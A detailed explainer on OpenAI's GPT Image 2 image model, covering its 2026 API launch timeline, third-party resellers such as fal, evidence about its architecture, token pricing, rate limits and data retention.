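# GPT Image 2 in the OpenAI API and on third-party platforms such as fal

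## What GPT Image 2 is and how developers got access

GPT Image 2 is an image generation and editing model that OpenAI released on 21 April 2026. It can create a picture from a written description, or use a description and one or more existing pictures to produce an edited version or a new image that imitates them. Most people use it in ChatGPT, where the feature is called ChatGPT Images 2.0. Developers use it from their own programs, through either an OpenAI account or another company that sells access, such as fal, Pixazo or Pollo AI. OpenAI has since released two newer versions but still sells this one.

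### Models, APIs, endpoints and tokens

GPT Image 2 is an OpenAI image model, which is software that has learned from a very large collection of pictures and text how to make new pictures on request. It accepts text and images as input and produces images. Its page in OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-Image-2*, lists audio and video as unsupported.

An API, or application programming interface, lets a program rather than a person send the requests. A furniture shop's website could send OpenAI the name of the model, a photograph of a sofa, a prompt asking for the same sofa in green velvet, and a few settings. The request also includes a secret key that identifies the account to charge. OpenAI returns the image as data, which the website can store or display.

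An endpoint is one address in an API that does one job. GPT Image 2 launched on three of them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company's dated list of changes to its API: v1/images/generations for making images, v1/images/edits for changing them, and v1/batch for jobs that can wait, at half the standard rate. (The model page is a worse guide on this point. Its list runs through every endpoint OpenAI has, speech transcription included, whether or not the model works there.)

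OpenAI bills by the token. In text, a token is a short run of characters, often a word or part of one. The number of tokens in a generated image depends on its size and quality setting (low, medium or high). In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an image he requested on launch day, a crowded scene in the style of the *Where's Waldo?* books with a raccoon holding a ham radio somewhere in it. At high quality and 3840 × 2160 pixels, the image used 13,342 output tokens, which cost about 40 cents at OpenAI's rate of $30 per million. The one-sentence prompt, at $5 per million text tokens, added roughly a hundredth of a cent.

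### ChatGPT Images 2.0 and gpt-image-2

ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a feature of ChatGPT, and gpt-image-2 is the model name developers use in API requests. They differ more than their names suggest because ChatGPT adds other software around the model. The ChatGPT feature has two modes, Instant and Thinking. In Thinking mode, the system works through the prompt first, can look up references on the web, and checks its output. According to TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2026), a launch summary from a site that follows unreleased AI features, Free and Go users get Instant, while Thinking is reserved for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

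*Introducing gpt-image-2* (2026), OpenAI's announcement on its developer forum, links the Thinking mode to "reasoning models", which are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. Some of the quality of a picture made in ChatGPT may therefore come from the reasoning model, which a plain request to v1/images/generations probably doesn't use. Anyone considering GPT Image 2 because of pictures made in ChatGPT should run the same prompts through the API before committing to it.

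Billing is also separate. A ChatGPT subscription covers image generation in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, with no API key. Calls to the image endpoints are billed to an API account. One developer, replying under OpenAI's announcement, reported that a Codex login worked only at Codex's own address. Since 28 October 2026, eligible Pro and Business subscribers who link an API account they own can claim up to $500 a month in free API credits, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

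### The GPT Image family

OpenAI's earlier image models were called DALL·E. The GPT Image line began inside ChatGPT in March 2025, and more than 130 million people made over 700 million images with it in the first week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). Developers got the model on 23 April, about four weeks after ChatGPT users. They didn't have to wait for GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI announced for ChatGPT and the API together in *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025).

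The dates below are those on which each model reached the API, from OpenAI's changelog as it stood in November.

| In the API since | Model | Name in a request |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | GPT Image 1 | gpt-image-1 |
| 6 October 2025 | GPT Image 1 Mini, a cheaper version | gpt-image-1-mini |
| 16 December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | gpt-image-1.5 |
| 21 April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | gpt-image-2 |
| 8 September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 | gpt-image-2.5-sunburst, gpt-image-2.5-flare |
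| 4 November 2026 | GPT Image 2.6 | gpt-image-2.6-sunburst, gpt-image-2.6-flare |

From version 2.5 on, each version comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare, and developers have to choose between them. Version 2.5 brought more precise editing and faster generation, and version 2.6 added vector graphics and animated GIFs. OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from the API on 12 May 2026, three weeks after GPT Image 2 arrived, and listed gpt-image-2 first among three suggested replacements.

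### April 2026, day by day

Three anonymous image models appeared in early April on LM Arena, a site where visitors compare the outputs of unnamed models and vote for the better one. fal's *What Is GPT Image 2?* (2026) dates the sighting to 4 April and credits the developer Pieter Levels and the investor Justine Moore with being among the first to point the models out in public. The models were labelled packingtape-alpha, maskingtape-alpha and gaffertape-alpha, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests next-gen Image V2 model on ChatGPT and LM Arena* (2026). By the time of that report, dated 6 April, all three were gone from the Arena. Some ChatGPT users still encountered the new model when OpenAI showed them competing images and asked which they preferred, and a few said they had the new model permanently.

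After the launch, TestingCatalog identified the three "tape" models as GPT Image 2, and there is little reason to doubt it. The same summary also lists two older codenames, Chestnut and Hazelnut, as aliases for the model. That looks like a mistake, since the site reported on 6 April that those two had shipped as GPT Image 1.5 in December.

OpenAI launched GPT Image 2 on Tuesday 21 April and held a livestream. Bloomberg published *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) at 7 pm UTC. The same day, Microsoft announced the model's general availability on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, in *Introducing OpenAI's GPT-image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026). fal, which rents out access to hundreds of image, video and audio models, also offered it that day. Its press release (fal, 2026) listed two working endpoints, openai/gpt-image-2 for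 new images and openai/gpt-image-2/edit for edits, and promised no waitlist.

The other two sellers announced the model within 48 hours. Pollo AI (2026) did so on 22 April, but its press release is addressed to "creators, marketers, and businesses" and doesn't mention an API. Pollo AI's *GPT Image 2 API Documentation* describes an endpoint for the model but gives no opening date, so 22 April is reliable only as the date the model became available on Pollo's website. On 23 April, Pixazo (2026) offered developers GPT Image 2 through its API, under the same key as Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance video model that Pixazo added at the same time.

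### When OpenAI's own API opened

Developer access to GPT Image 2 opened on 21 April, the day of the launch, although several people writing for developers that week said otherwise.

fal was one. Its explainer has GPT Image 2 live on fal "ahead of the ChatGPT Plus and direct OpenAI API rollouts", and warns that OpenAI's API usually trails ChatGPT by two to four weeks. TokenMix, which sells a gateway to many companies' models, went further. Under the account name tokenmixai (2026), in *gpt-image-2 API Developer Guide*, it told readers on 23 April that OpenAI's API would open in early May, and sent them to fal and to a reseller named APIYI in the meantime. A second developer post, by 정상록 (2026), in *GPT Image 2.0 is here*, repeats the early May date.

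OpenAI's own record conflicts with this. Its changelog entry for 21 April lists the model as "Released" for the generations, edits and batch endpoints. In the forum announcement, OpenAI tells developers they can use the model in the API "starting today" and lists the prices. In Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0*, an OpenAI representative describes a launch "across ChatGPT, Codex, and the API".

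Willison's raccoon test is the best single piece of evidence that the endpoint was working and not just announced, because he doesn't sell access to it. On 21 April he called gpt-image-2 with his own OpenAI key, through OpenAI's Python library, and got images back. The library did not yet list the new model, but the call went through because the library did not check the name he typed. The endpoint was therefore working for at least one ordinary customer before OpenAI had finished updating its tools.

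Segmind's *GPT Image 2 Pricing* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Segmind, another reseller, lists costs per image that it measured from live API calls on 22 April. It does not say whose API it called, so the table does not prove that OpenAI's was open. But it lists 41 cents for a high-quality 3840 × 2160 image, within a cent of what Willison's image cost, as one would expect if both prices were based on the same OpenAI rates.

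fal's page was last updated on 20 April, the day before the launch, so its remarks about OpenAI's API timing were a forecast, even though the page describes the model as already live. The forecast had little support, since GPT Image 1 took about four weeks to get from ChatGPT to the API but GPT Image 1.5, the more recent case, reached both at once. The "early May" date in the two developer posts may come from adding the same two weeks to the launch date of 21 April, which gives 5 May, though that is a guess. The TokenMix guide told readers that the API was not yet available, but it seems to have used OpenAI's API price list. It quotes token prices from what it calls OpenAI's official pricing page, and they match the announcement to the dollar.

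fal's claim has some basis, since platforms had the model before the public did. fal tells anyone who was testing "during the alpha period" that the old addresses no longer work, and its press release quotes Pollo's chief executive praising "the new Imagegen alpha models", which reads like a comment on a preview. fal may also have opened its public endpoints some hours before OpenAI on launch day, but neither company's notice gives a time. OpenAI's forum post doesn't settle the order, since it already mentions results that came in "just hours after launch". At most, fal opened to the general public hours before OpenAI, so developers who waited until May because of these guides did not need to.

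The guide also suggested APIYI, which may have been riskier for developers. APIYI (2026) first sold gpt-image-2-all, at $0.03 per call. By its own description, this was a "reverse-engineered solution" that operated ChatGPT's image feature from a program instead of using OpenAI's image API. The notice is timed 01:36 on 22 April (UTC+8), or 17:36 UTC on launch day, well before Bloomberg's story. APIYI could presumably move that fast because the model was already running inside ChatGPT. On 23 April, it added a separate offer under the plain name gpt-image-2. The TokenMix guide gives the three-cent price but uses gpt-image-2 in its sample code, so readers couldn't tell which of the two was on offer. A price far below OpenAI's, combined with a suffix on the model name, is a good reason to ask a seller what it is connecting to.

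### GPT Image 2 in December 2026

OpenAI still offers GPT Image 2, and at the end of November the model page carried no retirement notice. The name gpt-image-2 still points to the model's only snapshot (a dated, fixed version), gpt-image-2-2026-04-21. OpenAI nevertheless added transparent backgrounds to that snapshot, in preview, on 20 August. Accounts on the free tier cannot call the model. Paying accounts can make 20, 150 or 250 images a minute depending on their tier, and a developer complained about the 250-image limit under the launch announcement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), by September people were making more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT Images and the GPT Image models in the API combined, but the company did not say how many came from GPT Image 2. The model page still describes GPT Image 2 as "our state-of-the-art image generation model",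 although OpenAI has since released two successors.

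## Is it native to the GPT architecture?

OpenAI has said very little about how GPT Image 2 works, and the companies that resell it have filled the gap. In its launch-day press release, fal described the model as "built natively into the GPT architecture rather than as a standalone diffusion pipeline". GPT is OpenAI's family of language models, which write text one token at a time. Diffusion is the method behind the older DALL·E models. Most readers would take three things from fal's sentence:

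- One network handles both text and images.
- That network produces images autoregressively, predicting each piece from the pieces before it.
- Diffusion plays no part.

These can come apart, so each needs its own evidence. In particular, people often use "native" and "diffusion" as opposites, and they aren't.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time. In training, engineers add noise to real pictures and teach a network to undo the damage. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) sets out how the most widely used kind, latent diffusion, then makes a new picture:

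1. The system fills a grid with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The grid is called a latent, and it is a compressed stand-in for the picture.
2. A network reads the grid, removes some of the noise under the guidance of the prompt, and passes the result back to itself. It repeats this for a set number of steps.
3. A second network, the decoder, turns the clean grid into pixels.

The whole picture comes into focus together, and no corner of it is finished before the rest.

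*Generative Models* (2026) describes two systems that fit fal's phrase "standalone diffusion pipeline". In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a separate text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a diffusion network uses those numbers to denoise a latent, and a decoder produces the image. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 adds a stage in which a transformer, the type of network that GPT models use, converts the numbers for the text into numbers that describe an image. Diffusion turns those into a picture 64 pixels wide, and further networks enlarge it to 1,024 pixels. DALL·E 2 was standalone even though it contained a transformer, because the network that generated the picture was separate from the one that handled the conversation.

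### How an autoregressive model makes one

An autoregressive image model treats a picture as a kind of text. A tokenizer, trained beforehand, divides pictures into a grid and gives each cell a token from a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns. The model lays the grid out in a single line, left to right and top to bottom, and predicts the tokens in that order. *FlashAR* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for a prompt *c* and a picture of *N* tokens works out as:

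$$P(\text{picture} \mid c) = P(t_1 \mid c) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1, c) \times \cdots \times P(t_N \mid t_1, \dots, t_{N-1}, c)$$

Here *t*₁ is the first token, *t*₂ the second, and so on. The probability of the picture is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and all earlier tokens. A language model calculates the probability of a sentence in the same way, which is why one network can generate both text and images. After the last token, a decoder turns the grid of tokens into pixels.

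The drawback is speed. A grid of 64 by 64 tokens takes 4,096 predictions in a row, and a grid twice as wide and tall takes 16,384. *FlashAR* attempts to speed this up by predicting along the grid's diagonals, and a 64 by 64 grid has only 127 of them.

### Hybrids

A hybrid uses a transformer to predict tokens and a diffusion model to turn them into pixels. In the simplest version, the transformer predicts all the tokens first. The diffusion model then starts from noise as usual, guided by the tokens, which work like an extremely detailed prompt.

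*Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that mixes the two more tightly and could accurately be called either autoregressive or diffusion-based. The transformer reads the 16-by-16-pixel patch it has just made and produces numbers describing what should come next. A diffusion component starts from noise and takes 101 small steps to turn those numbers into a rough version of the next patch. A decoder converts that into pixels, and the process repeats.

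*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) presents another combination, in which a single network handles text and both interprets and generates images. It generates them mainly by a form of diffusion. Every cell of the grid starts out blank, or masked, and the model fills in cells all over the picture at once instead of drawing from top left to bottom right. On its schedule, about 71% of the grid is still masked halfway through the steps. Within each cell, though, a smaller component chooses several codes one after another, which is autoregression.

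A single network can support both autoregressive and diffusion generation. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a text model made by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive language model, to write by diffusion. The finished model can still write one token at a time. If GPT Image 2 were similar, fal's "native" and a rival's "diffusion-based" would both be accurate.

### What OpenAI has said

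OpenAI was fairly open about the first GPT Image model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes GPT-4o as an autoregressive model for text, audio, images and video, with "all inputs and outputs" going through "the same neural network". When image generation opened to ChatGPT users in March 2025, the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) placed it "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. The full document contrasts DALL·E, a diffusion model, with the newer feature, which it describes as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". Developers know that feature as GPT Image 1. *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, a news item from deeplearning.ai, describes its architecture as "Autoregressive (details undisclosed)".

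That is good support for two parts of fal's claim, one network and autoregression, as long as the model is GPT Image 1. It doesn't rule out diffusion, and OpenAI hinted that the model used it. One of the sample images in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a woman writing on a whiteboard, and OpenAI published the text it asked the model to put there. The text covers the pros and cons of using "one big autoregressive transformer" for text, pixels and sound. One drawback listed is "varying bit-rate across modalities", which presumably means that a picture takes far more data than a sentence. The suggested fix is to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder", and a small diagram in the corner reads "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels".

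Someone at OpenAI chose this text for a demonstration picture, so it isn't documentation, but it does describe a hybrid. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, reported much the same best guess at the time. In that account, GPT-4o generates patches from top left to bottom right, then passes the rough image to a diffusion model, which starts from it instead of random noise.

OpenAI has disclosed much less about GPT Image 2's architecture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers safety tests and watermarking and mentions neither diffusion nor autoregression. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September for the next version, has a section on training data but does not discuss architecture. According to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, research lead Boyuan Chen said OpenAI had rebuilt the model from scratch but declined to say whether it used diffusion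 or autoregression. index.vn reports that OpenAI described the new architecture as "GPT for images".

The phrase "GPT for images" is the closest OpenAI has come to supporting fal's claim. It could mean that GPT Image 2 is part of a GPT language model, that it is a separate model of the same type, or only that OpenAI hopes it will do for pictures what GPT did for text. Chen's refusal doesn't favour either method, but it makes the 2025 documents less useful, because a model that OpenAI rebuilt from scratch may not work the way they describe.

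*Image generation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes the models before gpt-image-2 as making images "by first producing specialized image tokens". This is weak evidence that gpt-image-2 works differently, because the line introduces a table of token counts for the older models, and GPT Image 2 has its own calculator. OpenAI may have made this distinction only because the billing changed.

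The resellers contradict one another. AI/ML API tells customers that GPT Image 2 uses "diffusion-based image generation". In its pre-launch explainer, fal expected "an entirely new, independent architecture not based on GPT-4o". That is compatible with fal's press release, since the model could be built into a later GPT. The explainer also calls DALL·E "a standalone diffusion model" and contrasts it with GPT Image 1, which it says generates images natively, token by token. In the press release, fal may simply have applied that contrast to the new model. Neither company gives a source.

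### An attempt to work it out from the pictures

In *GPT-ImgEval* (April 2025), Yan, Ye and colleagues tried to infer how GPT-4o turned its tokens into pictures. GPT-4o had no image API yet, so they wrote scripts that typed prompts into the ChatGPT website and collected the images.

The researchers considered the hybrid, which ends with a diffusion component, and VAR, a type of autoregression that predicts a small, blurry version of the whole picture and then a series of sharper ones. VAR seemed plausible because ChatGPT showed its pictures getting sharper as users waited. The researchers generated 10,000 images with each design from the same prompts and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier consistently labelled GPT-4o's images as diffusion.

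The classifier had only two labels, so an image made by some third method, such as plain token-by-token prediction with an ordinary decoder, would still have been labeled either VAR or diffusion. The classifier may also have picked up on something other than the generation method. Yan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o enlarged and sharpened its pictures at the end, which would leave traces of its own. Their evidence for that step is also uncertain, because the paper's text reports that a detector of such traces was 99% accurate on GPT-4o's images, while its table reports 78.25%. They acknowledged that they had no access to the architecture, and they offered four candidate designs, all ending in diffusion.

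The study and the whiteboard together make a hybrid the best guess for GPT-4o. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of GPT Image 2, and a result for a model from early 2025 doesn't show how GPT Image 2 works.

### What the token counts suggest

The token counts OpenAI bills for are another clue to the architecture. OpenAI's guide gives nine output-token counts for the older models, one for each combination of three sizes and three quality settings. Each count equals the number of rows in a grid times one more than the number of columns. Five of the counts are below.

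| Image size | Quality | Output tokens | Rows × (columns + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | Low | 272 | 16 × 17 |
| 1024 × 1024 | Medium | 1,056 | 32 × 33 |
| 1024 × 1024 | High | 4,160 | 64 × 65 |
| 1024 × 1536 | High | 6,240 | 96 × 65 |
| 1536 × 1024 | High | 6,208 | 64 × 97 |

The most likely explanation is that the older models produced a grid of tokens, with one extra token to mark the end of each row. Each cell would cover 16 by 16 pixels at high quality and 64 by 64 at low quality. The pattern doesn't show the order in which a model fills the grid, since *Intern Lumina U2* also marks its rows but works by diffusion. The only evidence for the order is OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o was autoregressive.

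GPT Image 2 doesn't fit the pattern. Its cheapest image, 1440 × 480 pixels at low quality, uses 54 output tokens according to *The Half-Penny gpt-image-2 Challenge*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. *OpenAI must document the input image pricing of gpt-image-2 (so I did)* reports that real requests at that size were billed for the same number. The image has 691,200 pixels, so each token would have to represent 12,800 pixels, a square about 113 pixels on a side. That is a large area for one token, which suggests that the tokens OpenAI bills may not be the units the model generates.

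This alone isn't very convincing. A GPT Image 1 token covered 4,096 pixels at low quality, so 12,800 is only about three times coarser, and a good diffusion decoder can fill in a lot of detail. Two other counts, from the forum thread *Livestream starting now*, are harder to explain. At high quality, a 1024 × 1024 image uses 7,024 tokens, but a 1536 × 1024 image, which is 50% larger, uses only 5,488. If every token covered a patch of the same size, the larger image would need more tokens. The 7,024 tokens also can't form a square grid, with or without an extra token per row.

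So OpenAI's output tokens for this model look more like a unit of price, and its calculator works out their number from the size and quality setting. This is only suggestive. The model might draw at one size internally and then enlarge the result, or make several passes. It might also use ordinary image tokens that never appear on the bill. None of this shows whether diffusion is involved.

### Reasoning before drawing

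Thinking mode in ChatGPT adds to the confusion, because there a language model clearly helps make the picture. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes a model that researches the prompt, plans the composition and works out how objects relate in space before generating the image. OpenAI writes more plainly in the system card that Thinking mode "adds reasoning and tool use to the image generation process".

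The user selects a thinking or pro model in ChatGPT, according to the launch message in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0; Available to all ChatGPT and Codex users* (2026). One prompt can then produce up to eight related images. The system card doesn't explain what passes from the reasoning stage to the drawing stage. It could just be a longer, better prompt.

However the thinking model and the image generator are connected, thinking affects the images. OpenAI tested safety with 3,112 prompts written to elicit forbidden images. In Instant mode, 22.0% of the images broke the rules before filtering. In Thinking mode, over repeated runs of the same prompts, 6.7% did. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one instead of carrying it out as written.

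There is less evidence about quality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* compares the modes on one difficult prompt, which includes a horse riding an astronaut. Both modes handled it, and the Thinking mode's image looked more like a photograph.

A plain request to OpenAI's image endpoints probably skips all this. The output options in OpenAI's guide are size, quality, format, compression and background, none of which enables reasoning. fal's sample request is similar, with a prompt and a few settings but no language model.

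OpenAI also offers the Responses API, where the developer chooses a language model and gives it image generation as a tool. In OpenAI's current examples, gpt-6-astra calls gpt-image-2.5-sunburst. The language model can determine whether to create a new image or edit one already in the conversation, and OpenAI charges for its tokens as well as for the image. This is the closest a developer can get to Thinking mode, though ChatGPT may give its models unpublished instructions and tools.

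This arrangement also counts somewhat against the idea that GPT Image 2 is part of the GPT that people chat with. OpenAI names and charges for the language model and the image model separately. It lists text as an input to gpt-image-2 but not an output, whereas GPT-4o could output both text and images. From the outside, the arrangement looks a little like the old setup in which ChatGPT wrote prompts for DALL·E. Interconnects blamed the gap between those two models for failures such as elephants appearing in pictures after the user had asked for none. Still, OpenAI could have made gpt-image-2 from a full GPT model and switched off its text output, and an API customer couldn't tell the difference.

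### How much of fal's claim holds up

fal is right in a loose sense that one model handles text and images, since gpt-image-2 takes both and returns a picture. There is no public evidence for the stronger reading, that it belongs to the same network as the GPT behind ChatGPT, and the way OpenAI packages it points mildly the other way. Autoregression is more likely than not, given the model's ancestry and the phrase "GPT for images", but OpenAI has had the chance to confirm it and declined.

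Nothing supports the idea that GPT Image 2 works without diffusion, and the best guess is that GPT-4o did use it. The sentence from fal rules out only a "standalone" diffusion pipeline, so it is consistent with a hybrid.

The answer matters very little to a buyer. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect or modify the network, and the price depends on the tokens OpenAI counts, however the model generates images. Knowing the architecture is mainly useful for deciding what to test. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o redrew the entire picture even when a user had marked only a small area for editing, which could shift colours and textures elsewhere. A shop that needs its product to stay identical while the background changes should check GPT Image 2 for the same fault, whatever its architecture. Because fal and OpenAI sell the same model, fal's description of the architecture is no reason to buy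 it from fal.

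## Choosing between OpenAI's API and a platform

Developers can send GPT Image 2 requests directly to OpenAI, buy access from a platform such as fal, or use a gateway that forwards requests on the customer's own OpenAI key. The model should be the same in each case, but the routes differ in who stores the images, whose limits apply, and how many companies' systems must work for a request to succeed. fal says it runs the model on its own engine, but its documentation suggests that it doesn't.

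### One request by each route

Suppose the furniture shop wants its photograph of the sofa redone in green velvet.

If the shop uses OpenAI's API directly, its server sends the photograph and prompt to v1/images/edits with the shop's OpenAI key. OpenAI scans the photograph for child sexual abuse material, as it does every image sent to this API, then makes the new picture and returns it as data. OpenAI charges the shop, and no other supplier handles the picture.

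The shop doesn't need an OpenAI account if it uses a platform. It sends the platform the prompt and, usually, a web address for the photograph. The platform queues the job, gets the generated picture from whoever hosts the model, stores it and sends the shop a link. The platform charges the shop and pays the host separately. The shop could lose access if the platform and the host had a dispute.

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, is an example of a gateway. The shop sends its request to Cloudflare with a Cloudflare token. Cloudflare's sample response has a keySource field set to "BYOK" ("bring your own key"), so the OpenAI key belongs to the customer. Cloudflare forwards edits to OpenAI's own edits endpoint. It also lists the same token prices as OpenAI, so it may offer to handle billing too, but when customers use their own key, the charge should go to their OpenAI account.

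fal documents a similar option. A customer who puts an OpenAI key in the openai_api_key field uses their own OpenAI account and quota. Anyone who holds that key can spend the customer's money, so it's worth creating the key in a separate OpenAI project with its own spend limit.

| Route | Who handles the prompt and pictures | Who charges the shop | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
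| Platform | The platform and the model's host | The platform | The platform, or the host by dropping the platform |
| Gateway with the shop's key | The gateway and OpenAI | OpenAI, plus any gateway fee | Either company |

### What fal, Pixazo and Pollo AI offer

At launch, fal advertised image generation, editing, upscaling and turning the results into video. It still has the widest range of services of the three. Its playground is a web page for trying the model without writing code or getting an API key. For programs, fal provides a queue and can send a message (a webhook) to the customer's server when a job finishes.

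fal also lets developers chain models. Its main example is to generate a small image at low quality and pass it to an upscaler, which enlarges it to 4K for less than a native 4K image costs. fal says developers "simply cannot do" this through OpenAI's API directly. That's true only in a narrow sense, because a developer can download an image from OpenAI and send it to any upscaler, fal's included. Chaining on fal saves some code and a second bill. Whoever does the upscaling, a label that came out misspelled will probably stay misspelled at 4K.

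Pixazo now offers more than a hundred models through one API key. Customers use Pixazo's OpenAI access rather than their own, although it calls itself a gateway. Its documentation, *GPT Image 2 API, GPT Image 1.5 API*, describes separate endpoints for generating and editing images. Both queue the job and return a URL to check every 5 to 10 seconds, and a webhook is optional. The URLs in the documentation differ from those in Pixazo's sales article, *GPT Image 2 API Pricing*, and the documentation is probably more reliable.

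TechIntelPro's *Pollo AI Integrates OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for High-Precision Content Creation* (2026) describes Pollo AI at launch as a "multimodal creation platform" for video, images and avatars. Its API uses a single endpoint for generating and editing images. A request with only a prompt produces a new image, and an edit request can include up to 16 reference images. The API has no mask field, so a shop that wants to change only the cushions in an image has to describe them in words. The endpoint's address has changed since an earlier version of Pollo AI's documentation, in which the model's name ended in "2-0".

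### Does fal run the model itself?

In its explainer, fal says it "isn't a reseller adding overhead on top of OpenAI's API". It says it has its own inference engine (the software that runs a trained model), with custom code for the graphics chips, and that this engine "runs GPT Image 2 fast".

To host GPT Image 2 itself, fal would need the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI hasn't published them. It could have licensed them to fal privately, but there is no public evidence that it did, and fal's documentation suggests otherwise. fal's page for the model, *openai/gpt-image-2*, has a "Partner" badge. According to fal's *FAQ*, models marked "Partner API" are "hosted by fal's partners", who also manage their availability. In an older version of the FAQ, fal said it "cannot guarantee their availability". Unless "Partner" and "Partner API" mean different things,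 somebody other than fal hosts GPT Image 2.

The own-key option also suggests that fal forwards all its GPT Image 2 requests to OpenAI. A request charged to a customer's OpenAI account and quota has to go there. fal might use another system for everyone else, but it would be odd to maintain two.

A platform's copy of GPT Image 2 may be hosted by a company other than OpenAI. Microsoft has offered the model on Foundry since launch day, and fal doesn't name its hosting partner. GMI Cloud is more open about its supplier. According to its *gpt-image-2-generate*, it bills customers for the tokens that OpenAI reports for each request.

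fal's claim to be an official partner is more believable. It had the model before the public did, which would have been hard without OpenAI's cooperation, and fal lists the licence as "Commercial use via fal Partner agreement". These are still fal's own statements, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have described the relationship publicly. Pixazo also calls fal an official partner with "direct infrastructure, not a simple proxy", but gives no source. The same article says fal has no unified billing across models, which is one of fal's main selling points, so Pixazo isn't much of a witness here.

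fal probably runs the queue, the storage and the other models in a chain, while a partner runs GPT Image 2. That would make fal a reseller with useful extras. Its engine may well speed up the upscaling step, but it can't speed up a model running on someone else's machines.

### OpenAI's entry conditions

OpenAI tells developers that they "may need to" verify their organization before using GPT Image models, but doesn't say who will have to. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, and a customer may face either or both. The business check can require official documents, a registered address and a tax or registration number. The identity check requires a person to photograph a physical government ID and sometimes take a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept scans or digital IDs, and each person can verify only one account or organization. OpenAI won't manually override a refusal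 or explain it in detail.

Verification has also failed for people who followed OpenAI's instructions. In *Organization verification error*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about the older gpt-image-1, a developer in India was still getting the error hours after verifying with a government ID, although access should have come within 15 minutes according to the error message. A platform may be the only practical option for anyone in this position, and both fal and Pixazo advertise that customers don't need an OpenAI account.

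GPT Image 2 has no free tier, so customers start on a paid tier called Build, which requires $5 in total credit purchases, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. Respan, a software vendor citing the same guide, lists thresholds of $100 for the next tier, Launch, and $500 for the one after that, Grow. OpenAI moves customers up automatically.

### Comparing the limits

OpenAI limits images per minute, while fal limits how many requests can run at once. The OpenAI figures below are from November 2026 and the fal figures from October.

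| Supplier | New paying customer | Highest limit without contacting sales | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 images a minute (Build) | 250 a minute (Grow); 150 on Launch | Returns an error |
| fal | 2 requests at once | 40 at once | Holds requests in a queue |
| Pixazo | "No fixed rate limits" | Same | Can return an error |
| Pollo AI | None given in its API documentation | None given | Not stated |

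fal's limits can be converted into a rate:

$$\text{images per minute} = \text{requests at once} \times \frac{60}{\text{seconds per image}}$$

If each image takes 30 seconds, a new fal customer, who can run two requests at once, gets 4 images a minute, and a customer at the 40-request limit gets 80. To match OpenAI's 20 images a minute with two requests at once, fal would have to finish each image in 6 seconds. To match OpenAI's 250 a minute with 40 requests at once, it would have to finish each in 9.6 seconds. fal promises product photographs in "less than 60 seconds", and a new customer would get 2 a minute if each took the full 60 seconds.

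fal's claim of "higher concurrency limits" than OpenAI's doesn't hold for an ordinary new account. Users can generate more images within the limits by asking for several in one request, and large customers can negotiate higher limits. fal is also stricter with new users than it was shortly before GPT Image 2 launched, when it allowed every user 10 tasks at once.

OpenAI bases a customer's limit on everything they have ever bought, whereas fal bases it on invoices paid in the last four weeks, so a fal customer's limit may drop after a month of lower spending. fal can also set separate limits for popular models.

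A customer may hit OpenAI's token limit before its image limit. On Build, the token limit is 250,000 a minute. Simon Willison's raccoon picture used 13,342 output tokens. OpenAI's guide isn't clear about whether image tokens count towards the limit, but if they do, a Build customer would get 18 such pictures a minute instead of 20.

fal's queue is friendlier when a customer goes over. OpenAI rejects the request, and OpenAI counts the failed attempt towards the limit, so a program that keeps resending makes things worse. It should wait for the time given in the error, or for longer after each failure. fal keeps a queued request until there's room, however long that takes. That suits a catalogue job running overnight. For a shopper looking at a loading screen, the developer should set fal's start_timeout, which drops a request that hasn't started in time.

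### What happens to the prompts and images

OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in. By default it keeps logs, which may include prompts and images, for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, which is available for GPT Image 2 and keeps their content out of those logs. Even then, OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

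OpenAI's half-price Batch mode isn't eligible for zero data retention. OpenAI keeps the data for those jobs until the customer deletes it, so a firm that needs zero retention can't count on the discount.

A platform keeps its own copies of requests and results. fal stores them for 90 days by default, three times as long as OpenAI keeps its standard logs. If the request ends up at OpenAI, OpenAI presumably logs it too. fal stores the image files separately, for at least 7 days. According to fal, anyone with a file's URL can open it until it expires, which matters if the image shows an unannounced product.

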